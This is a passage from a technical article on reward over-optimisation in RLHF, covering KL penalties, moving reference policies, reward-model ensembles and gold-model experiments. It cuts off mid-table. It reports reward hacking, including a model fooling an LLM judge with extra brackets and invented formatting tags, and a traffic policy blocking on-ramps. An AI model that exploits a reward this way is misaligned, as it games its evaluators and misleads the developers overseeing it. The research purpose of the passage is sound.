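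High scores then come mostly from mediocre actions with large positive errors. Actions scoring at least 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74, but those scoring at least 3 average only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because the mediocre actions with the highest true reward need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. With either limit, the average true reward stays bounded, and it falls over part of the range as selection becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also finds that light-tailed errors can make optimisation harmful when the errors depend on the true reward.

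The dependence that matters most in practice is probably the one in the three-answer example, where the reward model is wrong about something it rarely saw. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and marked a response as unsupported if it contained a token that, by this model's predictions, would not occur in that data. When comparing a new response with one from the initial policy, the reward model agreed with the larger model 75.9% of the time on supported responses and 58.1% on unsupported ones (guessing would give 50%). Unsupported responses also became more common as policy training went on.

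The distance that matters is therefore the distance from the reward model's training data, and measuring from the reference policy works well only if that policy produced similar data. If a company trains its reward model on reactions to one version of an assistant but measures KL divergence from another, a small divergence doesn't mean that the reward model was trained on suggestions like those of the updated policy.

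### What a radius buys

A small enough step protects against the surrogate's error but not against a wrong reward, because the harm from a wrong reward shrinks only in proportion to the step. In the two-completion example, the update causes a loss at every radius because the learned reward ranks the completions in the wrong order. In the three-answer example, the learned reward is right about the common answers, so the update produces a gain at any KL radius below about 0.6. An operator can't tell which case applies from the radius alone.

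The distance limit does guarantee a limit on the loss, even when the error is unknown, because the total variation limit applies to the true reward as well. In the coding assistant, the true reward is a probability. If the total variation from the reference policy is at most 0.05, which a KL divergence of 0.005 is enough to ensure, the true reward can fall or rise by at most five percentage points, however wrong the reward model is and however heavy the tails of its errors. This cap depends on the total distance from the reference policy, so if an operator limits only the distance from the previous version, each update can add further loss.

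## Does limiting each update limit the total change?

Limiting each update does not limit the total change, because the algorithm measures each update from the policy left by the previous one. Small steps in the same direction add up, and the KL divergence from the original policy grows faster than the number of steps.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a robot controller draws each motor command from a normal distribution with mean m and a fixed standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between two such policies is

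KL = (m₁ − m₂)² / (2σ²)

If N updates each move the mean by the same amount in the same direction, with a KL divergence of d per update, they move it N times as far as one update does, and the total KL divergence is N²d. Twenty updates of 0.01 nats each therefore give a total of 4 nats. The mean moves 0.14 standard deviations per update and 2.8 in total. The total variation distance from the original policy is 0.06 after the first update and 0.84 after the last.

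If the updates went in random directions instead, the total change would average Nd, or 0.2 nats. Noise in the logs produces updates like this. A reward model that overrates the same actions each time pushes the policy in the same direction, so its errors accumulate much faster than noise does.

The same thing happens to the coding assistant with two actions. Suppose each update makes long completions as probable as a KL radius of 0.01 allows. Their probability rises from 20% to 26% after one update, 53% after five and 85% after ten. After ten updates, the KL divergence from the original policy is 1.04, close to the 10² × 0.01 = 1 that the formula for normal distributions gives. The learned reward has risen from 0.34 to 0.47, but the true reward has fallen from 0.28 to 0.22, although no single update lowered the true reward by more than about 0.007.

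An operator could try to limit the total change by shrinking the radius. But to keep the total within 0.5 nats over 100 updates in the same direction, each update would have to stay within 0.00005 nats, which would make learning very slow from the start.

### Repeating an update weakens the penalty

A KL penalty measured from the previous policy has the same weakness. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each action's probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. If the next update starts from that policy and uses the same learned reward, it multiplies by the same factor again. After N updates,

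π_N(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(N r̂(a)/β)

A single update from π₀ with the coefficient β/N would give exactly this policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same result. It assumes that each update reaches the exact optimum, that the policy can take any form, and that the learned reward stays the same. (If the developers retrain the reward model between updates, the successive scores add up in the exponent instead.)

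In the earlier example of three answers, the reward model overrated the third, which was worthless. Five updates with β = 1 have this effect:

| Update | Probability of the third answer | Average true reward | KL from the previous policy | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.540 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.554 | 0.023 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 0.544 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
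| 4 | 24% | 0.462 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.278 | 0.23 | 3.3 |

A single update with β = 0.2 would produce the policy in the last row. The five divergences between successive policies add up to only 0.47, about a seventh of the total change.

A fixed radius moves the policy along the same path in steps of different lengths, because the best policy within a radius has the same form. Either kind of limit controls how fast the policy moves but doesn't stop it, and eventually the policy gives the highest-scoring answer almost every time.

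The total change is smaller if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so repeated updates remove the wrong answers and leave the correct ones in their original proportions. If the original policy was right 30% of the time, the KL divergence from it never exceeds −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.2 nats. In the three-answer example, it approaches 6.9 nats because the policy converges to an answer that originally had a probability of 0.001. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to whichever fully successful policy is closest in KL divergence to the starting one.

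### Fixed and moving references

A penalty from a fixed reference policy does limit the total change. Suppose each update maximises the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy and λ times the KL divergence from the previous policy. If training starts from the reference policy, every later policy has the form π_ref(a) exp(η r̂(a)), rescaled, and each update changes η to

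η_new = (λ η_old + 1) / (β + λ)

With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, η rises from 0 to 0.67, 1.11 and 1.41 over the first three updates, and approaches 1/β = 2. The probability of the overrated answer never exceeds 1.8%, however many updates follow. λ affects only how quickly η approaches its limit.

A fixed reference also limits improvements that the reward model has scored correctly. It adds computation too, because the reference model must process every response in full, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as computationally demanding at scale.

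Some developers, including DeepSeek-R1's, therefore periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a long run whose score on programming-contest problems suddenly dropped, and others in which progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. The developers reset the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state, and training could then continue. Because they reset the two together, the result doesn't show how much the new reference contributed.

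By the derivation above, training to the optimum k times, each time with the latest policy as the reference, has the same effect as training to the optimum once with a penalty coefficient of β/k. If a company did this every day for a year, its effective coefficient would be β/365.

| What the algorithm measures from | Long-run effect with an unchanged learned reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The previous policy only | No limit on the total change | Slower learning if the radius is small |
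| A fixed reference policy | The policy settles at a distance that β determines | Further improvement stops, and the reference model needs memory and computation |
| A reference that moves periodically | Each move allows further change | The same computation, and a weaker limit on the total |

Training can also restart from the base policy in each round, so that no round starts with the policy changes from earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found this the most robust choice in simulations, although it left less room for optimisation. The reward model also improved between rounds in those simulations.

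### Can moving the reference reduce over-optimisation?

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the reference reduces over-optimisation. If moving it only weakened the penalty, over-optimisation should get worse.

They worked with offline methods, mainly Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

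−ln σ(βg)

where σ is the logistic function and g measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response compared with the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The researchers moved the reference in two ways:

- A soft update sets the reference model's parameters to α times the policy's plus 1 − α times their old values, after every training step.
- A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference model every τ steps.

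The experiments compared hard and soft updates with a fixed reference for DPO and two similar methods, IPO and KTO. The models had 2.8, 6.9 or 12 billion parameters, and the tasks were dialogue and summarisation. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of responses for each comparison. Hard updates with τ = 512 won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and soft updates with α = 0.6 did so in 10.

The gains were larger for some 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for length:

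| Method, starting from Llama-3-Base | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper and replicated its set-up, so small differences in training could explain part of the gap. Soft updates improved DPO less with a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions, from 40.3% to 43.5%.

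To test for over-optimisation, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with different values of β and had GPT-4 score its answers for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At small KL divergences from the original model, fixed and moving references gave similar scores. At larger divergences, the models with a fixed reference got worse sooner, and those with a moving reference reached a higher peak score. The researchers conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the same benefit as moving the reference.

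This need not contradict the derivation, in which moving the reference and lowering β produce the same policy, because DPO training doesn't normally reach the optimum that the derivation assumes. If each pair appears with only one label, the loss keeps falling as g grows, so the result depends on when training stops. Two policies at the same KL divergence from the original can also have moved in different directions.

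Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the direction changes because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and raises the probability of text outside the dataset. As g grows, the loss becomes flatter, which makes this shift hard to reverse. Moving the reference to the current policy resets g to zero and restores the curvature. In a small artificial task, DPO with a fixed reference shifted probability to sequences outside the data, and moving the reference reduced the shift.

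How often the reference moves also matters. On summarisation, hard updates every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO by 47.4% to 42.0%, but updates every 64 steps lost by 30.4% to 59.6%. This agrees with the derivation, since more frequent moves weaken the total penalty. However, frequent updates don't always do worse, as the successful Llama 3 runs moved the reference every 32 steps.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a more direct test, with an explicit reward model and a larger model standing in for the true reward. They trained models to summarise posts and measured how often the larger model preferred their summaries to the dataset's own:

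| Model | GRPO, fixed | GRPO, moving | DPO, fixed | DPO, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Moving the reference helped GRPO in three of four cases but made little difference to DPO, so the advantage that Gorbatovski and colleagues found did not reappear here.

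For GRPO, the researchers also compared a moving reference at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. According to the derivation, the two should match after the reference has moved five times. The learned rewards were similar, but the stand-in for the true reward was much higher with the moving reference. Gradually lowering β with a fixed reference also helped, but less. So the derivation predicts the learned reward quite well but doesn't fully account for which policy the optimiser finds.

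Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between moves of the reference leads to flatter regions, where small changes in the policy's parameters hardly affect the learned reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. In one run, the reward model's error and the size of the gradient both fell late in each period. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, and a language model's actions are discrete. When they tuned both a moving and a fixed reference on a more general set of instructions, the moving one scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% on three model sizes, and the fixed one scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%.

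Moving the reference can therefore produce a better policy in a limited training run, but it doesn't cap the total change. An operator who moves it for this reason needs a separate limit on the total change, measured from a fixed policy.

### The case for dropping the reference penalty

Several recipes for training reasoning models omit the reference penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and OLMo among them, but note that the Kimi developers kept the penalty for stability. The usual reason for omitting it is that a program can check a mathematical answer however far the policy has moved from the reference model, so the penalty slows learning without protecting against much error in the reward.

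Ackermann and colleagues compared the two choices on school-level maths problems. In one version a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model judged them, with access to the correct answer. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models actually solved:

| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
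| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program scored the answers, the penalty hurt the smaller model's performance and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When the judge scored them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems without the penalty. In one example, the smaller model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers did not tune the penalty for these tests, so a better coefficient might have done less harm or given more protection.

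A reward based on users' reactions is much more like the judge than the program. So the success of reasoning models trained without a reference penalty is little reason to drop the penalty from a product that learns from its users.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Total change can also cause forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. This can happen even if the reward is correct, because the reward measures only performance on the new task.

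Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier performance on the unrelated benchmarks, although it had no KL penalty.

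The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting under both methods. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition task. In the image task, total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained at most 58%. The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π). The usual RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which did nearly as well, at 93%.

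To test whether the learning algorithm itself was responsible, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, and it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They think reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting because its data is on-policy, so it reweights answers the model already gives instead of imitating answers from elsewhere.

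Other tests give weaker or conflicting results:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less.
- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that scores for safety and helpfulness fell as models moved further from their starting point during maths training.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six results for each combination of model and task.
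- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that remembered more than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question whether on-policy data is necessary. In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 percentage point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on old ones. This is compatible with a link between how far a model moves and how much it forgets, since these settings probably leave the model closer to where it started.

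Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason for the mixed results. Forgetting depends on how much the policy changes on the old tasks, and the new task reveals this only if it is similar enough. They prove that average reward on an old task can change by at most

B √(H × KL / 2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and KL is the average divergence per token on that old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, the limit is 0.16.

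In one study, researchers trained image-and-text models on five tasks in succession. Across three model sizes, a KL penalty on the current task's data reduced learning and did not consistently improve final accuracy. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average final accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%, but the researchers' own method, which discourages changes to the parameters that earlier tasks had changed most, reached 67.3%.

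The measured distance therefore depends on the data used to measure it as well as on the reference policy. If most of a coding assistant's users write Python, its average KL divergence on current requests could stay small while its answers in rarer languages changed a lot. To notice this, the operator would also have to measure the divergence on a stored set of requests in those languages.

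## How well do these limits prevent over-optimisation in experiments?

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward for many versions of a policy, and collecting enough human judgements for that is very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on preference labels it generated to supply the learned reward. Many later experiments use the same design.

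### How the true reward rises and falls

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues trained the smaller ones on up to 90,000 pairs of responses, always labelling the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each reward model in two ways, using PPO with no KL penalty and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to 5.9 nats.

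With both methods, the gold score typically rose and then fell while the learned reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
PPO: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the PPO formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, this happens at four times the peak's KL divergence.

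The position of the PPO peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, and if it is 4, the peak is at 403. A modest error in β would therefore badly misplace the peak, so choosing a radius by fitting the formula to the early part of a run would be risky. The best-of-n formula has better support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

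Larger reward models helped. In the PPO runs, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew while α hardly changed, which made the peak higher and later. More data helped too, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially.

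A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered much more than policy size. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for another.

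### What newer experiments add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula for the over-optimisation curve also fits DPO and similar methods. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so a drift towards long answers does not fully explain over-optimisation.

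Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true reward has standard deviation σ, the developers have M comparisons, and the policy may move K nats from where it started, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. The K part is the sub-Gaussian limit from the error bounds, applied to the true reward. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the largest of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average.

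The limit grows very slowly with data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move, since increasing K stops helping once K exceeds the data term. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3 nats. But the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Developers train reward models because they expect them to generalise to such responses.

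To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in gold score across all values of n in best-of-n selection. For the smallest reward model, curves in √ln M and ln M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in this peak, so the results barely distinguish the two. Curves in √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. The results were similar when they reweighted the responses by exp(r̂/β), which gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty, instead of selecting the best one.

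This is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but the number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and some of the improvement probably came from the greater variety. The researchers also did not train a policy. PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so an operator should not use the formula to set a radius in nats for PPO.

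### A KL penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several different KL penalties. The gold score at a given KL divergence from the original policy was the same for every penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as if they had stopped training sooner. The penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened.

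They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of the total KL divergence in these runs, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. This is a reason to limit each update even when the main worry is the learned reward, but the evidence is a single observation from one set-up.

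Newer results suggest that the true reward can depend on the path a policy takes during training, as well as on its KL divergence from the original policy. Ackermann and colleagues experimented with moving reference policies and found that training for longer between moves gave a higher gold score for the same KL divergence.

Even if a penalty and early stopping lead to the same policies, the choice between them matters in a product that keeps learning. To stop early, an operator has to notice when the true reward peaks and then end training. A penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy lets training continue while keeping the policy at roughly the same distance. Both methods need some measurement of the true reward, either to find the stopping point or to choose the penalty coefficient.

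Neither limit changes the learned reward that the policy is trained to maximise. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge and argues that developers should correct the learned reward directly. Several remedies attempt this.

### Combining several reward models

One way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

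Suppose a good answer competes with a worthless one that some of the models overrate:

| | Good answer | Worthless answer, models disagree | Worthless answer, models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.4, 1.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.0 from every model |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

Taking the mean still ranks the worthless answer first when two models overrate it badly. Taking the minimum or penalising variance prevents this, but none of the three methods helps when all the models make the same mistake, which is a real possibility if they share a pretrained network and training data.

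Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. Their main results used reward models with 44 million parameters. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random, because human raters often disagree.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three ensemble methods ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, or about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The methods that took the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance among its scores showed no over-optimisation, but the method that took the mean score did when labels were noisy.

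Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and the final gold score was much lower. The ensemble and the KL penalty therefore worked better together than either did alone. If the ensemble gives lower scores to most of the responses that a single model would overrate, the KL penalty can be weak enough to allow useful learning.

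The variance between the reward models' scores helps explain the difference. When the policy trained on the mean score from noisy reward models, the variance of their scores for its responses grew to about 2.5 times the initial level, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. Four or five reward models were enough, and the method still helped when they were nearly as large as the policy.

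The PPO runs that reach 150 on Coste and colleagues' KL scale are not necessarily 150 nats from the original policy. They estimated KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the two policies, which is accurate only for small changes. If the log-ratio were 10 for every response, the KL divergence would be 10 nats, but this formula would give 50.

### Estimating uncertainty with one reward model

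Keeping five large reward models in memory is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty from one. The last layer of a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, e, and the learned reward is a weighted sum of them. Zhang and colleagues assume that these numbers describe the response well and that the main source of error is the weights. Their uncertainty estimate is

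U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eeᵀ

The sum runs over the responses in the reward model's training data, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, I is the identity matrix, and b sets the level of caution. U is small for responses that resemble many training examples. If λ is 1 and e has length 1, then 9,999 training examples in the same direction as e give an uncertainty of b/100, while three give b/2.

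The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so the researchers also checked the uncertainty estimate against a gold reward model. The estimated uncertainty generally rose as the gap between learned and gold reward widened during PPO training. Disagreement between three smaller reward models tracked the gap less closely, especially for summaries.

The training method AdvPO keeps the usual KL penalty and adds a penalty for uncertainty about the reward, which it applies to the policy's average response instead of to each response separately. Suppose two equally likely responses have e = 1 and e = −1 along a direction whose reward weight is poorly known. An error in that weight raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the average score doesn't change. AdvPO therefore applies no uncertainty penalty, whereas a penalty on each response would lower both scores. AdvPO measures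 the average relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people.

In the tests with a gold model, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both dialogue and summaries, while AdvPO stayed closer to the original policy and kept a high gold score. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies. They combined GPT-4's judgements with human ones because GPT-4's depended on the order of the answers.

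| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins – losses | Summaries: wins – losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0% – 20.0% | 75% – 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% – 25.0% | 55% – 39% |
| Three reward models, with a variance penalty on each response | 43.0% – 30.5% | 77% – 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% – 30.5% | 74% – 17% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its large lead on summaries came from using reference responses. When PPO used them too, the lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. AdvPO's lead was modest on the dialogue data, where the reference responses were of mixed quality. To expect the larger gain, a company would need good reference responses to its users' requests.

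*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to give cautious scores. A policy trained on the fine-tuned model did not exploit it, even without a KL penalty, while a policy trained on the original model did. The paper concludes that the penalty is unnecessary with such a reward model. That conclusion depends on the scores being cautious for every kind of response the policy might find, and an operator can check only some of those responses.

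### Limiting the parts of the reward, or the responses that count

A learned reward is often a sum of several scores, for example one for relevance and one for politeness. Constrained RLHF limits each score separately. Developers look for the point at which raising a score further makes answers worse, and the algorithm reduces that score's weight once the policy reaches that point. An assistant that is already polite enough then gains nothing from adding more compliments. The method limits the reward instead of how far the policy moves, but developers can find the right limits only by measuring the true reward.

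Dai and colleagues' reward model was much less accurate on responses unlike its training data, so they try to keep the policy away from such responses. Their method gives low values to tokens that the training data would not support and leaves the estimates for other tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages a shift towards good responses that are common in the reward model's training data. But the reward model also makes mistakes on responses similar to its training data, and Dai and colleagues' method does not correct them.

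### Limiting which situations the policy reaches

Limiting action probabilities may not be enough when actions affect later situations, as in the earlier example of the insulin controller. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tested limiting changes in how often the policy visits each combination of situation and action. They trained a classifier to distinguish the new policy's visits from the original policy's, used its output to estimate the distance between the two, and subtracted a penalty based on that distance from the reward.

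They used four simulated tasks and a chatbot. The simulations had rewards that someone had written by hand and that left out or distorted part of the true goal. In the traffic task, for example, the reward was average speed, and the unrestricted policy learned to block motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. The chatbot used a learned reward and a larger reward model as the true one. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin, and higher numbers are better:

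| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Watering tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
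| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Training with no limit was disastrous in every task, and every limit in the table prevented most of the damage. Improvement over the original policy varied much more. The chi-squared limit on visits achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Limits on actions brought almost no improvement in either task.

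Measuring visits made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. For the chatbot, where the two kinds of limit are equivalent, chi-squared led KL by 0.13. That lead is small given the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs, though chi-squared was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The case for limiting visits is therefore strongest for systems such as coding agents, whose edits change the program they see next.

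These figures are for the best coefficient for each type of limit, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. An operator would have to guess the coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared limits and limits on visits worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may be more useful in practice than a slightly higher best score. The table has no row for a policy trained without a limit and stopped early, so it does not show how much of the chatbot's loss early stopping would have avoided.

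### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes these experiments practical, but it is also a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could exploit theirs with enough optimisation, so they did not train a chatbot directly on it. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of better answers when the policy has moved far from its starting point, which is where researchers look for over-optimisation.

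The gold model and the smaller reward models may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues built all of theirs from GPT-3 models and warn that the models' similarities could make the results unrepresentative. If both models overrate confident answers, training will raise both scores and the experiment will show an improvement. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama model as the gold model and Qwen models for the learned reward, though models from different companies can still learn the same errors from similar text.

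A larger omission is the difference between what people choose and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves this out because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. A gold model trained on developers' reactions to the coding assistant would predict only whether they accept a suggestion, so a remedy for over-optimisation could perform perfectly in the experiment and still lower the true reward.

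Experiments with random label noise don't test how well these limits handle a bias that most users share. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of their labels, and a third of the labels in Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiments differed from the gold model's ranking, but these errors were random, so they tend to cancel out as data accumulates. If most developers overrate long completions, more data makes the reward model more confident that long completions are good. Five reward models trained on those developers' reactions would probably agree with each other, and AdvPO's uncertainty estimate would be low because long completions are common in the data.

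The experiments also keep conditions fixed that would change in a live product. Their prompts come from fixed datasets, and no users change their habits in response to the policy. The reward model usually stays frozen during training. Coste and colleagues collected all their feedback before training the policy, and they leave open whether an ensemble helps as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new feedback.

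## What changes when the learned reward is updated along with the policy?

When a product learns in use, the company can collect new labels after every policy update and refit the reward model, which may correct an error before the policy has moved far. This works only if the new labels don't contain the same error as the old ones.

### The policy follows the sum of past estimates

If the KL penalty, with coefficient β, measures distance only from the previous policy, and the company refits the reward model before each update, the successive estimates add up in the exponent. After N updates,

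π_N(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp([r̂₁(a) + r̂₂(a) + … + r̂_N(a)] / β)

We can split the estimate in round k into the true reward r, an error b that every round shares, and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Over N updates, the estimates sum to Nr + Nb plus noise with standard deviation σ√N. The true-reward and shared-error terms grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only as its square root.

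For example, suppose an assistant offers two suggestions equally often, and the first is better by 0.1. Each round's estimate of this gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The company can make one large update with β = 0.1, or 25 small ones with β = 2.5 and a fresh estimate each time. Without a shared error, both plans raise the log-odds of the better suggestion by 1 on average, but they differ in how often they go wrong:

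| Chance that the policy moves towards the worse suggestion | One large update | 25 small updates |
|---|---|---|
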